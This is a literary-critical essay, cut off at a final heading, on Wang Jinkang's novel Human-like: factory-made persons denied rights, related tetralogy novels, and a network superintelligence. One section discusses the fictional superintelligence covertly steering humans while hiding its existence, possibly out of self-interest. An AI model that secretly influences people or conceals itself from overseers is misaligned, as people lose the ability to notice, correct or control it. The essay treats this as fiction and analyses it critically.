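# Wang Jinkang's novel Human-like (类人) and the line between made and born persons

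## What is Human-like, and when was it published?

*Human-like* (类人, *Leiren*) is a science fiction novel by the Chinese writer Wang Jinkang, published by the Writers Publishing House (作家出版社) in Beijing in 2002 or 2003. It imagines a society whose factories make people, the leiren of the title, from non-living matter. According to *Scientific Intervention and Human Predicament*, by the literary scholars Deng Gen and Xie Yirong (2021), leiren match born humans in looks and mind and differ only in having no fingerprints, yet they count as goods, and an owner may destroy them after a set number of years. In a second strand of the plot, an intelligence greater than that of humans has arisen among the world's computers.

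### The author

Wang was born on 24 November 1948 in Henan province and began writing fiction late. In *Wang Jinkang*, a survey of his career, fellow science fiction writer Zhao Haihong (2013) describes him as a gifted schoolboy who wanted to be a theoretical physicist and who finished secondary school in 1966, just as the Cultural Revolution began. He did farm work for three years, then worked as a pattern-maker at an iron mine and in a diesel engine factory. When China restored university entrance examinations, he won a place at Xi'an Jiaotong University. He graduated in 1982 and became a senior engineer at a petroleum machinery plant, where he developed heavy chassis for special vehicles.

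Wang began writing because his ten-year-old son wanted stories. He wrote down one that the boy had praised and sent it to *Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), then China's only science fiction magazine. It ran in the May 1993 issue as "Adam's Regression" (亚当回归) and took a first prize in that year's Galaxy Awards, the country's main science fiction prize. Wang went on to win at that level six years running. In 1999 he asked the jury to leave him out to give newcomers a chance, and then he paused his writing. He resumed in 2001, and *Human-like* dates from the first years after his return.

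*Human-like* also belongs to Wang's shift from short fiction to novels. Xu Yanli (2022), in *Science, Reason, and Philosophy*, counts 91 shorter pieces by Wang in magazines, 49 of them in *Science Fiction World*, and says he turned mainly to novels after 2003. Wang told Xu in August 2020 that he had gradually learned how to write novels from the four books that include *Human-like*, and had mostly written novels from then on. He had earlier written *The Balance of Life* (生死平衡, 1997), which Zhao classes as a novel, about a folk doctor whose theory of immunity defeats a smallpox attack.

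### Date, title and series

The available evidence narrows the year of publication only to 2002 or 2003, because the two sources that date the book disagree. Deng and Xie cite the Writers Publishing House edition as 2002, while the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wang Jinkang* lists the same publisher but gives 2003. Deng and Xie's date carries some weight because they quote the novel by page number, so they evidently worked from a copy. The encyclopedia's listing looks less reliable because it marks the place of publication and the binding as unknown, and it classes the book as a collection, whereas Deng and Xie, like Xu, discuss it as a single novel. Still, a reference list can easily contain a wrong year, and a book released around New Year could appear under either date. Neither source gives a month.

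The English title is unsettled too. The character 类 means a kind or category, and also "to resemble"; 人 means a person. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the title as "Category", which leaves out "person". The English abstract of Deng and Xie has "Humanoid", which is closer. "Human-like" keeps the sense of resemblance, but no English version can keep the wordplay on 人类, the ordinary Chinese word for humankind, which has the same two characters in the opposite order. Deng and Xie use both words when they write of a blurred line between 人类 and 类人. All of these English titles are critics' glosses. The encyclopedia names the translators of some of Wang's works in English, such as Carlos Rojas for "The Reincarnated Giant", but it records no translation of *Leiren*.

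*Human-like* forms part of the New Human tetralogy (新人类四部曲). Deng and Xie date the other three volumes, *Leopard Man* (豹人), *Cancer Man* (癌人) and *Dolphin Man* (海豚人), to 2003, all from the Henan People's Publishing House in Zhengzhou. Each has its own premise and its own kind of new human:

- In *Leopard Man* a sprinter who carries cheetah genes runs 100 metres in 9.39 seconds. On a night of full moon he loses control and bites his fiancée to death, and the story ends in a courtroom.
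- In *Cancer Man* a company clones a girl, Hela, from cancer cells. Her body regrows whatever it loses, and organ traders want to breed more of her kind for parts.
- In *Dolphin Man* a nearby supernova has made the Earth's surface deadly. Survivors re-engineer their descendants for life in the sea, and one of them goes further and passes human intelligence on to dolphins.

Deng and Xie introduce all four books as stories about gene editing, a description that suits the other three better than *Human-like*. A sprinter with cheetah genes, a clone from a tumour and a thinking dolphin all start from something alive, and each has an ancestry of a sort. Leiren, on Deng and Xie's own account, consist of non-living matter, so they have no parents of any species. Yet an observer would find them the hardest of the new humans to tell from the old ones. Origin therefore matters most in *Human-like*,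 because leiren and born humans hardly differ in looks or mind.

Wang often built novels out of earlier, shorter pieces. Xu lists such pairs, including the story "Leopard" (豹) and *Leopard Man*, and remarks that the later book tends to repeat the plot or cast of the earlier one while widening its subject. Xu does not list *Human-like*, but its network plot draws on the 1999 story "The Beekeeper" (养蜂人). The closest forerunners of the leiren themselves are two stories that share the novel's theme but none of its plot.

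### Two earlier stories about successors

In "Adam's Regression", an astronaut named Wang Yadang (亚当 is the Chinese for Adam) returns from a voyage of 202 years to find that the Earth belongs to "new humans", people with computer chips in their brains. One of the few unaltered people left is the aged brain scientist Qian Renjie, who created the new humans but now refuses the implant himself. Qian hints that Adam should accept the implant and use it against the new humans, because only someone with the higher intelligence it confers could find a way to defeat them. Adam has the operation, but once he can think as the new humans do, he sees that the plot was ridiculous and compares himself and Qian to the last two old monkeys who refuse to use fire. The story ends with him sighing over the decline of the old civilisation.

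Zhao admires the ending because it drops the convention that humans must win, and notes that Wang gives it a Chinese colouring by alluding to Li Ling, the Han dynasty general who had no choice but to live among a foreign people. According to Xu, a sorrowful defeat would have moved readers more and a victory would have been more conventional, but Wang chose neither because he thought the change could not be reversed. Adam reaches this view only after the operation, however, and the story leaves open whether he has understood something or simply become someone else.

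"The Song of Life" (生命之歌, 1995) replaces the altered human with a robot. Its scientific premise is that the will to live has a material form, and the robot Yuanyuan has that will. Yuanyuan has grown up as the young son of a scientist, Kong Zhaoren. When Kong comes to see what a machine that wants to survive will mean for humankind, he turns a gun on Yuanyuan. His daughter, Kong Xianyun, loves Yuanyuan as a brother and has tried to protect him, but in the end she picks up her father's pistol and goes to kill the robot herself. As Zhao tells it, she expects the old humans to lose anyway and wants to give them a little more time.

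Zhao treats the two stories as opposite answers to the question of how the old kind of human should act towards the new kind that is about to replace it. Adam joins the successors, while Kong Xianyun takes up arms against hers and is about to shoot her brother, whom she loves. Both stories assume that the successor is stronger. The second relies heavily on this assumption for its moral argument, because the threat to the species is supposed to justify the killing.

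In "The Song of Life," one small robot is both a family member and a being who may supplant humankind. *Human-like* divides these roles between two kinds of creature. Its leiren, according to Deng and Xie, have the same looks and intelligence as people, so they are equals, though law and habit keep them in a lower place. Wang moves the superior mind into the computer network. He can therefore ask how a made person should be treated without first settling whether that person will supplant humankind.

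The theme runs through much of Wang's fiction. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's profile *Wang Jinkang 王晉康 1948-* observes that his work often shows more advanced forms of life replacing humans. In *“老王”的科幻长征* ("Old Wang's" long march in science fiction), a review of a volume of essays on Wang, Hu Sile (2016) names both early stories and the tetralogy, and argues that the new humans' troubles in these works all have to do with us, the unreliable "old humans". That seems right for leiren, since nothing in the make-up that Deng and Xie describe would cause them difficulty if people did not own them.

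### Reception

*Science Fiction World* ran a special feature on Wang in its May 2002 issue. According to Zhao, it contained two novellas, "New Requiem" (新安魂曲), about a voyage around a closed universe, and "Seeds of Mercury" (水星播种). The same issue carried an essay by Yao Haijun, later the magazine's chief editor, on Wang as a builder of the foundations of Chinese science fiction. Zhao doesn't mention the feature including an extract from *Human-like* or a notice of it. On either dating, the novel was at most a few months old by then and may not have been published yet.

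"Seeds of Mercury" shows what Wang was thinking about in this period. A laboratory accidentally produces a new form of life made of metal, and a businessman inherits the task of sowing it on Mercury. A disfigured billionaire stays there as its god, waking once every ten million years to guide it towards civilisation. After a billion years the creatures, in a religious frenzy, carry his body into the sunlight, which destroys it. They then declare him a false god to escape the blame. As in *Human-like*, humans create a people from lifeless matter, but here the creatures wrong a maker who is their guardian, whereas in *Human-like* the makers wrong the people they create.

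Critics have written little about the novel. Zhao's survey moves from the short fiction of 2001 and 2002 to *Ant Life* (2007), *The Cross* (2009) and *We, Together* (2011) without mentioning *Human-like* or the tetralogy as a whole. CUHK's list of Wang's best-known works also omits it. The timing may be part of the reason. Yao called the 1990s "the Wang Jinkang era", and Zhao agrees, but adds that from 1999 the rise of Liu Cixin, who later wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, drew readers towards a more sweeping style, and that Wang's more cerebral stories lost some of their appeal. *Human-like* came out during those years. It still seems to have remained well known among enthusiasts. Hu names it with *The Cross* as a title that readers know well, and praises both for their grasp of biotechnology.

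Xu describes *Human-like* in a single clause, as a novel about the clash of technology with morality and the ethical boundary between the human and the "non-human". More usefully, Xu writes that Wang's fiction in general is not necessarily outstanding in literary quality, characters or narrative technique, but has stayed at the front of Chinese science fiction in depth of thought. Wang has conceded some of the criticism of his characters. Zhao reports his view that his central figures are usually scientists who live by reason, which makes his range of characters rather narrow. This is a particular handicap in a novel about leiren, because readers need to meet some who are vivid as individuals if they are to believe that leiren have inner lives like anyone else's.

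Liu Weiping (2021), in *惊奇·忧思·法自然* (wonder, worry, following nature), finds that Wang judges technology by what it does for humanity as a whole, above standards centred on the individual. Zhao sees the same preference in *The Cross*, where the survival of the species may outweigh the life of a single person, and notes that it conflicts with mainstream values. If Wang reasons the same way in *Human-like*, he has a motive to take seriously the human fear of competition from leiren, and the novel may not be a simple plea for their freedom.

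Deng and Xie discuss the novel at greatest length, in two parts of their article, one on higher intelligences and one on the ethics of made people. They admire the tetralogy for the questions it raises about the future. Their one complaint about its science is that Wang passes too quickly over what gene editing involves.

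## What separates leiren from natural humans in the novel?

Leiren come off a production line and have no fingerprints, while natural humans have human parents. Deng and Xie find hardly any other difference between them, yet society in the novel bases a system of ownership on the distinction.

### Manufacture

The table compares how the new humans of the tetralogy come about, following Deng and Xie's account of the four books.

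| Novel | Starting point | Method | Bodily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-like* | Non-living matter | Production line | A human body without fingerprints |
| *Leopard Man* | Human genes | Insertion of African cheetah genes | Record speed, along with a predator's violence |
| *Cancer Man* | Cancer cells from a character's grandmother | Cloning, then growth in a woman's womb | Tissue that keeps regrowing |
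| *Dolphin Man* | Human survivors, and dolphins | Artificial insemination and gene insertion for the humans; a mix of human and dolphin genes for the dolphins | Humans with webbed feet like a frog's; dolphins with human intelligence |

Gene editing alters chosen stretches of DNA in a living cell, and cloning grows a new individual from the DNA of an existing one. Both leave most of the building to living cells, whereas a factory that starts from lifeless material must produce the whole organism itself.

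Deng and Xie's complaint about the thin treatment of gene editing fits the other three books best. In *Human-like*, the corresponding gap is how dead matter becomes a living body, which their article does not explain. It is therefore unclear whether leiren carry ordinary human DNA that someone has assembled from chemicals. If they do, a geneticist could not tell them from other people, and they would differ only in their history. If they do not, a laboratory test could identify a leiren who looks human.

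According to Xu, Wang tried to make even difficult science clear in his short stories, and would consult an authority over a single concept. Liu, however, finds that "Seeds of Mercury" gives convincing technical detail but skips the critical steps, including how the new life first arises. Liu defends such omissions, arguing that they make the story less rigorous but free the imagination, and that readers will accept an invented technology if it is consistent and drives the story. This defence seems fair for *Human-like*, where the moral problem would be the same however the leiren were made. It works less well for *Leopard Man*, because the trial in that novel depends on how genes affect a person's character.

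### Fingerprints

Fingerprints can be used to identify individual people, since even identical twins have different prints. Leiren have blank fingertips, which distinguish them from natural humans but can't be used to tell one leiren from another.

Examining someone's fingertips can reveal whether they were made or born, but not how they think, what they feel, or whether they can be trusted. The test can also get a person's origin wrong. People with adermatoglyphia, a rare inherited condition, are born without fingerprints, so a society that went by fingertips alone would class them as goods.

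The mark is still convenient for natural humans, as a comparison with Wang's *Seek/Destroy Alien K* (追杀K星人, 1999) suggests. In Xu's summary, people fear an attack from the planet K and resolve to kill everyone in whom the aliens may have planted instructions, so anybody could fall under suspicion. In *Human-like*, most natural humans can clear themselves by holding out a hand, so they can maintain a harsh system without much fear of being mistaken for leiren.

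Deng and Xie do not settle whether the makers leave the fingerprints off on purpose. The blank fingertip could be a deliberate label, which the factories could drop whenever they chose, or an accident of a process that cannot produce prints. Either way, it would not be a reason to treat leiren worse.

### The rules

Deng and Xie describe the legal position of leiren in a few lines, which come down to four rules:

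- Leiren count as goods, and the authorities control them strictly.
- They have no right to marry.
- They have no right to have children.
- Once a set number of years has passed, an owner may destroy a leiren at any time.

The first rule ought to make the next two unnecessary, because goods have no rights of any kind. A society needs rules on marriage and children only for beings who might want both, so these rules are hard to reconcile with the classification of leiren as things.

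The rule on children also protects the classification itself. Deng and Xie report that leiren lack the right to reproduce, which leaves open whether they physically can. If they can, a leiren's child would be a born person with a made parent, and the child of a leiren and a natural human would be even harder to classify. As long as leiren have no children, officials never have to decide such cases, and everyone in the country is plainly either made or born.

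The fourth rule is the harshest. Once a set term ends, the owner may choose to end the leiren's life at any time, even if the leiren has done nothing wrong. Deng and Xie do not say how long the term is or mention any appeal.

Wang had used a fixed term differently in an earlier story, "Adam's Regression". Liu relates that the inventor of the brain implant in that story lays down three commandments for its use. The second requires the implant to switch itself off after ten years and leave its carrier in a fully natural state for at least 100 days, after which the carrier alone decides whether to restart it. Liu reads this as a chance to reflect and to resist what technology does to people. Unlike these new humans, who can use the pause to judge their own condition, leiren who reach the end of their term wait for somebody else's judgement.

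Liu traces the social order of *Human-like* to business. Humans mass-produce leiren, and the industry gives rise to a dark hierarchy that causes many tragedies. This is a useful addition to Deng and Xie, who focus on the rules themselves. Manufacturers and owners would lose property if leiren became legal persons, so they would have reason to defend the line between leiren and humans even if they privately doubted it. Liu argues more generally that Wang's worries about technology are really about the evil in human nature.

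### Life on either side of the line

Critics have described this society more fully than the story Wang sets in it. Deng and Xie name two characters, Yuhe Jianming (宇何剑鸣) and Qihong Degang (齐洪德刚), in discussing a single scene. Sima Linda, who has merged with the network superintelligence, uses the power line to enter a computer that has no network connection and reveals his identity to the two of them. Deng and Xie present the scene as a higher intelligence showing itself to a lower one, which implies that the pair represent humankind. They do not give the pair's occupations, connect either of them with a particular leiren, or name any leiren, so what follows concerns leiren as a group.

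Deng and Xie write that leiren have, over the years, become cautious, given up their own feelings and desires, and submitted completely to human rule. Their verb for giving up, 割舍, means to part with something one is attached to, so leiren must have had feelings and desires to begin with. Their word for submission, 服膺, suggests sincere acceptance and not just outward obedience, so leiren seem to have come to believe in their place, or at least behave as though they do.

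This caution is the only difference in character between leiren and natural humans that Deng and Xie report, and they present it as developing over time. If leiren begin with the same psychology as everyone else, the caution cannot be part of their design. A person whose owner may one day destroy him has good reason to avoid giving offence. The owner's power makes the servant meek and undemanding, but the owner could easily conclude that leiren are meek by nature and want nothing.

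Some natural humans do not share the owners' outlook. Deng and Xie describe a group who are neutral or sympathetic towards leiren and have grown fond of them through living alongside them. But these people waver when faced with equality in practice, because natural humans would have to share their rights, and their children and grandchildren would have to compete with leiren in every field.

The sympathisers hesitate because they fear that leiren will compete with their grandchildren in every field, not because they doubt what leiren are. They would not fear this unless they believed, as their affection for leiren has persuaded them, that leiren are as capable as natural humans. That is the main thing a defender of leiren would want them to admit.

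The fear has some basis, but it applies to some of the rules much more than others. Taking away owners' power to destroy leiren would deprive them of some property but do little harm to other people's grandchildren. Giving leiren the right to have children could matter more, because their families could grow without limit. For now, though, humans run the factories that make leiren and so control their number. People worried only about numbers could ask for fewer leiren to be made and still grant full rights to those who already exist. Deng and Xie do not report that any of the sympathisers suggests this.

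Deng and Xie draw on the critic Lü Chao, who identifies three successive attitudes to artificial intelligent life in Western literature: refusal to accept it, control through enslavement, and coexistence. The society in *Human-like* is clearly at the stage of control. Deng and Xie argue that to reach coexistence, humans have to overcome their own deep-rooted failings as well as obstacles of technology and habit. The sympathisers support this argument, since they have lost the habit of contempt but self-interest still holds them back.

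### The trial in "Leopard"

Two other works by Wang show what such a line can do to an individual character. The earlier is "Leopard", which *Science Fiction World* ran in June and July 1998 and Wang later expanded into *Leopard Man*. Zhao gives the fullest account of it. At the Athens Olympics, the sprinter Xie Baofei breaks the 100 metres record by a huge margin. An anonymous informant, who turns out to be Xie's father, a Chinese American scientist, leads a Chinese sports journalist and a veteran athlete, Tian Yanbao, to discover that Xie carries cheetah genes. Xie kills his lover Tian Ge, who is Tian Yanbao's cousin. While Xie is still out of his mind, Tian Yanbao strangles him in a rage and goes on trial for murder.

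His lawyer does not deny the killing. He argues that a leopard man is not a human being and that human law does not apply to him, and the court acquits. (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction outlines the plot differently, with a bonus contract from sponsors and the rape of a fan, and mentions no trial. Deng and Xie's account of the expanded novel agrees with Zhao about the killing and the courtroom, though it does not give the verdict.)

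The defence is that murder is the killing of a human being, and Xie was not one. It depends on the second claim, and a passage that Deng and Xie quote from *Leopard Man* gives a reason for it: human nature and animal nature can no more be separated from the genes that underlie them than sharpness can from the edge of a knife. But the two critics themselves describe the genetic differences at issue as slight. A court would need to know how many cheetah genes it takes to turn a man into something else, and the passage does not specify this.

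Officials had also treated Xie as human when it suited them. In *Leopard Man*, a speech about his record declares that he has run only 100 metres but humankind has crossed several centuries. He represented the whole species when he ran, but after his death the lawyer argues that he did not belong to it.

The argument also proves more than the lawyer needs. If human law does not apply to leopard men, no court could have tried Xie for killing Tian Ge. Anyone else could also kill a leopard man with impunity, even without a grievance. In one respect this leaves Xie worse off than a leiren, because someone who destroys another person's property normally has to answer to the owner, and Xie has no owner. Pleading extreme provocation might have reduced Tian's punishment without affecting the victim's legal standing.

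The lawyer's reasoning about genes unexpectedly implies that the law should protect leiren. If a being's nature follows from its physical make-up, and leiren have the make-up of natural humans, then they have human nature. His other arguments don't exclude leiren either. He tells the court that the human body is the best balance that human conditions allow, and that endlessly improving people's running would eventually turn them into cheetahs. Leiren have no such enhancement to upset that balance. Someone who wanted to exclude both Xie and leiren would have to judge Xie by his genes but leiren by their origin.

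Professor Xie takes the opposite view in court. According to Zhao, he argues that no sharp division exists between humans and animals, that crossing them to improve humankind is progress, and that society resists the idea just as it once resisted the theory of evolution. He uses the first claim to defend his research rather than to insist, as a father might, that his dead son was a person whose killing mattered. Liu regards him as the real culprit of *Leopard Man*, so absorbed in scientific innovation that he has lost ordinary family feeling. The lawyer in the novel likewise calls the person who tries to take God's place the true criminal.

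That verdict on the father may well be right, but it does not settle what the son was. Deng and Xie discuss the tetralogy alongside the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twins to make them immune to AIDS. They describe a public quarrel over whether He was an angel or a devil. One can condemn him without thinking less of the twins. Similarly, a reader may conclude that nobody should have built leiren and still object to destroying them.

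### Hela in *Cancer Man*

Unlike the leiren, Hela, the cloned girl of *Cancer Man*, grew in a woman's womb. Her Chinese name, 海拉, is also the name for HeLa, the cell line that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951 and that laboratories still grow. Deng and Xie explain that a company called PPG creates her from a cancer cell, and that Suma, the daughter of its chairman, Robertson, carries the pregnancy. Robertson feels guilty towards his daughter, but he and the interests he represents refuse to accept that Hela has the same identity and rights as other people, and he means to keep her only as a plaything to comfort Suma.

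The case against her rests on the cell she came from. Deng and Xie quote a statement from the novel that no rational person would call the offspring of a single-celled organism one of their own kind. This argument is weak because the cell came from a human being, the grandmother of a character named Paul, and every natural human also begins as a single cell. It works only if one treats a piece of a woman's body as a separate organism, like an amoeba.

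PPG has a strong motive for describing it that way, because Hela's tissue regrows and a population of people like her could supply organs without end. To win over the public, a man named Ian has the company promote a science fiction novel, *The Undying Gods* (不死的众神), which contains its real plan, while its official statement offers only empty phrases. In the book, the people of 2015 live like the gods of Olympus. They replace worn-out hearts and livers as a mechanic replaces bearings and oil seals, taking the parts from herds of cancer people. Ian hopes to awaken the selfishness in human genes and weaken current morality a little. He expects that voters who can have another hundred years of youth will not let a muddle of bioethical rules stop them.

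Being born did not protect Hela. Her treatment suggests that the line in *Human-like* might also shift, because people who profit from a class of beings can usually find some fact about their origin to hold against them. If a factory began to grow leiren in women's wombs, their owners could stop talking about production lines and point instead to the lifeless matter from which the first cell came, much as PPG points to the tumour.

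Hela responds to ill-treatment differently from leiren. Liu writes that being hunted for their organs twists the cancer people's character and makes them hostile to society. Leiren, by contrast, live under constant control and become careful and obedient. In both novels, ill-treatment shapes a character that others may mistake for inborn nature. After Hela returns to human society, religious believers and extremists drive her back into hiding. With Native Americans and clones, she founds an underground kingdom where artificial wombs produce the next generation. Its members thus decide how many of their kind there will be, a power that leiren never have in Deng and Xie's account.

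She also wants to bear a child and found a people of her own, which Deng and Xie take as evidence that she shares the feelings of other humans. She becomes pregnant, but the cancer cells spread through the embryo's cells and kill her, which ends the hope of a cheap supply of organs.

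## Why does the novel add a mind that lives in the computer network?

In the second strand of *Human-like*, humans live under the influence of a higher mind that they cannot perceive, just as leiren live under human control. This strand comes from the short story "The Beekeeper", published in *Science Fiction World* in September 1999. Yamamoto Noriko, who translated the story into Japanese in 2015, notes that a 2012 edition of the novel has chapters called "The Death of Sima Linda" and "The Beekeeper", and that the old plot is now one part of a larger story with several main characters. The entry *养蜂人 (lit. The Beekeeper)* in Paper Republic's database of Chinese writing lists an English translation by Carlos Rojas, and the Big Sky Library, a catalogue of Asian speculative fiction, places it in the Spring 2013 issue of the magazine *Pathlight*.

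### "The Beekeeper"

The story takes the form of a police inquiry. Lin Da, a brilliant young researcher in Beijing who studies computer intelligence, dies at his computer after taking a large dose of sleeping pills. One line remains on the screen: the beekeeper's edict, do not wake the bees. The computer recorded the line at 3.15 in the morning, shortly before he died. The keyboard has only his fingerprints and his girlfriend's, and she spent that night with another man. The police briefly wonder whether the words came over the internet.

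Two investigators track down the beekeeper, Zhang Shulin, who moves his hives around the country to follow the blossom. They find a cheerful man with nothing to hide. Lin had visited him several times to talk about bees and told him that he was the bees' god. Lin even made him put on his protective net out of season for a photograph, because it looked like a crown.

In Lin's comparison, Zhang carries the hives to new sources of nectar, takes most of the honey and divides the colonies so that they multiply. He decides nearly everything that matters in a bee's life, but no bee can conceive of a beekeeper. Lin wondered whether they might still have some inkling of him, and perhaps felt less free than wild bees. Zhang mentioned that if a keeper takes too much honey and puts some back in winter, the bees can tell that they did not gather it, and they stop working. Lin asked whether this might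 be a childish protest against a god's charity. Zhang laughed and said that they were only insects and seemed quite content.

Humans may be in the same position. Lin told pupils at a Beijing school that bees have labour, language and societies that have worked for at least 60 million years, but that they stopped developing because their brains were too small. He then asked whether the human brain, at 1,400 grams, might also have a limit.

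Before he died, Lin telephoned his grandfather and told him he believed that God exists, that God has intervened in human evolution with good intentions while hiding the traces, and that human intelligence, scattered among separate brains, will never understand God's thinking. Lin could not stand the thought that he was being watched as he ate and slept, the way people watch monkeys, or that scientific research was like a mouse blundering through a maze.

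Critics disagree about who this god is. Zhao takes it to be the computer network and asks whether Lin is a bee that has woken up. Xu, who mentions that Wang later expanded the story into a novella, writes of God and the creator but not of computers. The story supports both readings. Lin believed that the world's network had already become intelligent beyond human understanding, which favours Zhao's. But a network a few decades old cannot have guided the evolution of the species, so either Lin's god is older than the network or he is talking loosely about where humankind is heading. *Human-like* leaves no doubt that its higher mind lives in the network.

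### Sima Linda and the power line

In the novel, Lin Da becomes Sima Linda (司马林达). Wang kept some of Lin Da's lines almost unchanged, including the speech to Zhang about gods and bees, which Deng and Xie quote from *Human-like*. The main difference is that Linda comes back, having merged with the network superintelligence (超智力体). This collective mind exists as electronic information and, in Deng and Xie's summary, lives only to think and explore. It also supplies the low-level services that people need.

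Humans do not notice the superintelligence because their own limited intelligence confines them to a "pipe". When it interferes in their lives, they attribute the result to a miracle, fate or coincidence. Those who resent it can do little more than the bees who spoil the keeper's honey. The pipe recalls the computer cable at the end of "The Beekeeper", a long, dark tunnel through which a schoolgirl at her new computer sees only what the network chooses to show her.

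A lower intelligence can therefore learn of a higher one only if the higher one shows itself, as Linda does when he reaches Yuhe Jianming and Qihong Degang through the power line of their computer, which is disconnected from the network. Unplugging the network cable doesn't ensure privacy, because the computer still needs its power cable to run.

Linda breaks the keeper's edict, which Wang repeats in the novel, just by appearing. Deng and Xie attribute this to his incomplete merger with the superintelligence, since a mind that fully belonged to it would not prompt humans to notice it. So the part of Linda that speaks up is presumably still human. That would suit the Lin Da of the story, who offered the school his lecture unasked and took no fee. If Linda is their only informant, his listeners are learning about the superintelligence from its least typical member, and they cannot check what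 he tells them.

The edict can seem kind, since bees who never wake escape the despair that killed Lin Da. It also suits the keeper, because bees that do not know he is there give him no trouble. Deng and Xie wonder whether humans who have woken up will resist or come to terms. They add that, if freedom is the standard, even the friendliest higher mind will subtly change how people think and feel when it intervenes.

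### A critical number of computers

Wang gives a short account of how such a mind could arise, in a passage that Deng and Xie quote. It has four steps:

1. A single computer is not conscious and can only carry out human orders.
2. It therefore corresponds to a single neuron in the human brain.
3. Once the number of computers reaches a critical point, self-awareness (我识) arises automatically, and superintelligence with it.
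4. This mind lacks the many limits of the human brain, so it will undoubtedly surpass human intelligence in the end.

Zhao connects "The Beekeeper" with holism, the view that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Lin's favourite example is bees. One bee has only a nerve cord and a few clusters of nerve cells, yet a colony builds comb at angles that use the least wax. The police in the story don't understand the idea. They mishear the Chinese word for self-awareness as the name of a stone and ask whether it is like a kidney stone.

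The third step is the weak one, because number alone does not explain why a mind should appear. The cerebellum holds about four-fifths of a person's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. How neurons work together evidently matters more than how many there are. Likewise, connecting a million computers would not be enough unless the signals between them formed some pattern that could support thought. The passage from the novel omits this condition, which Wang had included in 1999, when the schoolgirl who heard Lin's lecture tells the police that the brain's 14 billion neurons produce self-awareness only when they combine in a certain order in space and time.

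The word "critical" also implies a more precise theory than Wang provides. It reminds the investigators of the atomic bomb, but physicists can calculate a critical mass because they understand how each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Even for uranium, shape matters as well as quantity, since a lump that would explode as a sphere will not explode as a thin sheet. Nobody in the story knows of a comparable process for minds, and the girl admits this. Lin also gives no figure for the threshold. Estimates of the network's capacity range from 10 billion to 100 billion "standard human brains", and he says the exact number is meaningless because the network passed the threshold long ago. This makes his claim almost impossible to refute, especially as the mind hides.

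The example of bees supports his idea less than he supposes. The critical number he asked Zhang about was the size at which a colony swarms. When a colony reaches that size, about half the workers leave with the old queen, which produces two ordinary colonies rather than a more intelligent one.

The comparison between a computer and a neuron is shaky too. A computer already contains an enormous number of switches, so if quantity were enough, one large machine could become conscious by itself. The schoolgirl in the story also suggests that the kind of machine matters. She says that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had no "I", but that things changed greatly with optical, quantum and biological computers.

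*From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, by the Xiamen University philosophers Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, offers better support for parts of the account. It bases the possibility of conscious AI on functionalism and multiple realisation. Functionalism defines a mental state by the job it does, and multiple realisation means that different materials can do the same job. If both ideas are right, computers could in principle do the work of neurons. But functionalism also makes the arrangement of the parts decisive, so it doesn't support explaining a mind by the number of its parts.

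Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, offers some support for the novel's sudden jump to superintelligence. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (a critique of the idea that AI develops continuously), he compares the path from narrow AI to superintelligence to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. One crack lies where a tool becomes an agent, and another where an agent comes to know things in its own right. Wang's superintelligence crosses both at once. However, these are changes in what a system does, and Yang's argument does not imply that adding more computers would cause them.

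"Undoubtedly" is too strong for the last step. Unlike a skull, a network can grow, but it may have limits of its own, such as the time signals take to cross it.

None of this does much harm to the novel as fiction, because a reader can accept the superintelligence as a premise. Wang evidently liked the premise, because he used it again with superintelligences made of other parts. Liu mentions "The Mayflower" (五月花号), in which microscopic organisms form one, and Zhao adds "Desert Earthworms" (沙漠蚯蚓). Wang seems to treat the formation of such minds as a law of nature that applies to both living cells and machines.

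### Where the analogy breaks

Deng and Xie point out that humans created the network, unlike bees, which did not create their beekeeper. They describe a loop in which humans make the network intelligence, which then intervenes in human development while still living in human society.

This changes the balance between the two sides more than the critics acknowledge. Zhang could sell his hives and find other work, but the superintelligence, as far as Deng and Xie describe it, has nowhere else to live, and it presumably needs people to run the power stations and replace worn-out machines. Its services may resemble the honey that a keeper puts back in winter to keep the colony alive for his own benefit. The order not to wake the bees also looks more prudent, since people could shut the superintelligence down. Deng and Xie regard it as relatively neutral and friendly, and nothing they report contradicts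 that, but self-interest would lead it to behave the same way.

Wang tried other versions of the relationship. Liu describes "The Story of a Life" (一生的故事), set 300 years ahead, in which computers far more intelligent than people serve them so devotedly that they decline into idiot emperors. In "Sunday Virus" (星期日病毒), people end up as well-kept pets. The machines in these stories do harm by serving too well, while the superintelligence of *Human-like* is occupied with its own thinking. In *We, Together*, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes as the story of God himself, God is an alien who has been hiding on Earth for aeons. Zhao explains that he raised life on Earth to a higher level and then watched over it, so he is much closer to being both maker and keeper. His people had also seeded other civilisations, and one of these destroyed the civilisation of his home world, so in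 that novel too, making someone does not keep the maker safe.

### Made minds above and below

Wang may have put both leiren and a superintelligence in *Human-like* to show that being made cannot be what puts leiren at the bottom. Humans own the leiren, but they are quietly steered by the superintelligence, which is also a human product. This is an interpretation, since Deng and Xie discuss the superintelligence under human survival and leiren under ethics, and do not compare the two.

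The superintelligence makes it hard for natural humans to justify their position. If they argue that makers rank above what they make, they place themselves above leiren but also above the superintelligence, which ignores any such ranking. If they argue that the more intelligent should rule, they can explain the superintelligence's position but not their own, since leiren are as intelligent as they are. Neither principle produces the novel's order, which rests on power. Humans control the factories, and the superintelligence can act on people without their knowing.

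A defender of the line could reply that factories make leiren on purpose, whereas nobody designed the superintelligence, which arose among computers that people had built. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should favour humans. If a mind escapes its makers' authority because they did not intend to create it, then leiren are subject to humans only because somebody planned them, not because of their abilities.

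Sima Linda is even harder to classify as made or born. Lin Da, his counterpart in the story, has parents and grandparents, and nothing in Deng and Xie's account suggests that Sima Linda began life differently. He was apparently born, but he now belongs, though not completely, to a mind that humans made. The usual test of examining fingertips would not help Yuhe Jianming and Qihong Degang classify him, because he arrives through the power line and has no fingertips to examine.

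## Does being made instead of born change what a person is owed?

Being made is no good reason to rank a leiren below a natural human, but it does give the makers of leiren duties that strangers do not have. The philosophers who support these conclusions wrote about artificial minds, genetically designed children and visitors from other planets, not about Wang's novel. Their arguments also apply easily to leiren because, as Deng and Xie describe them, leiren look human and have human minds but are made in a factory instead of being born to parents.

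### The ontogeny principle

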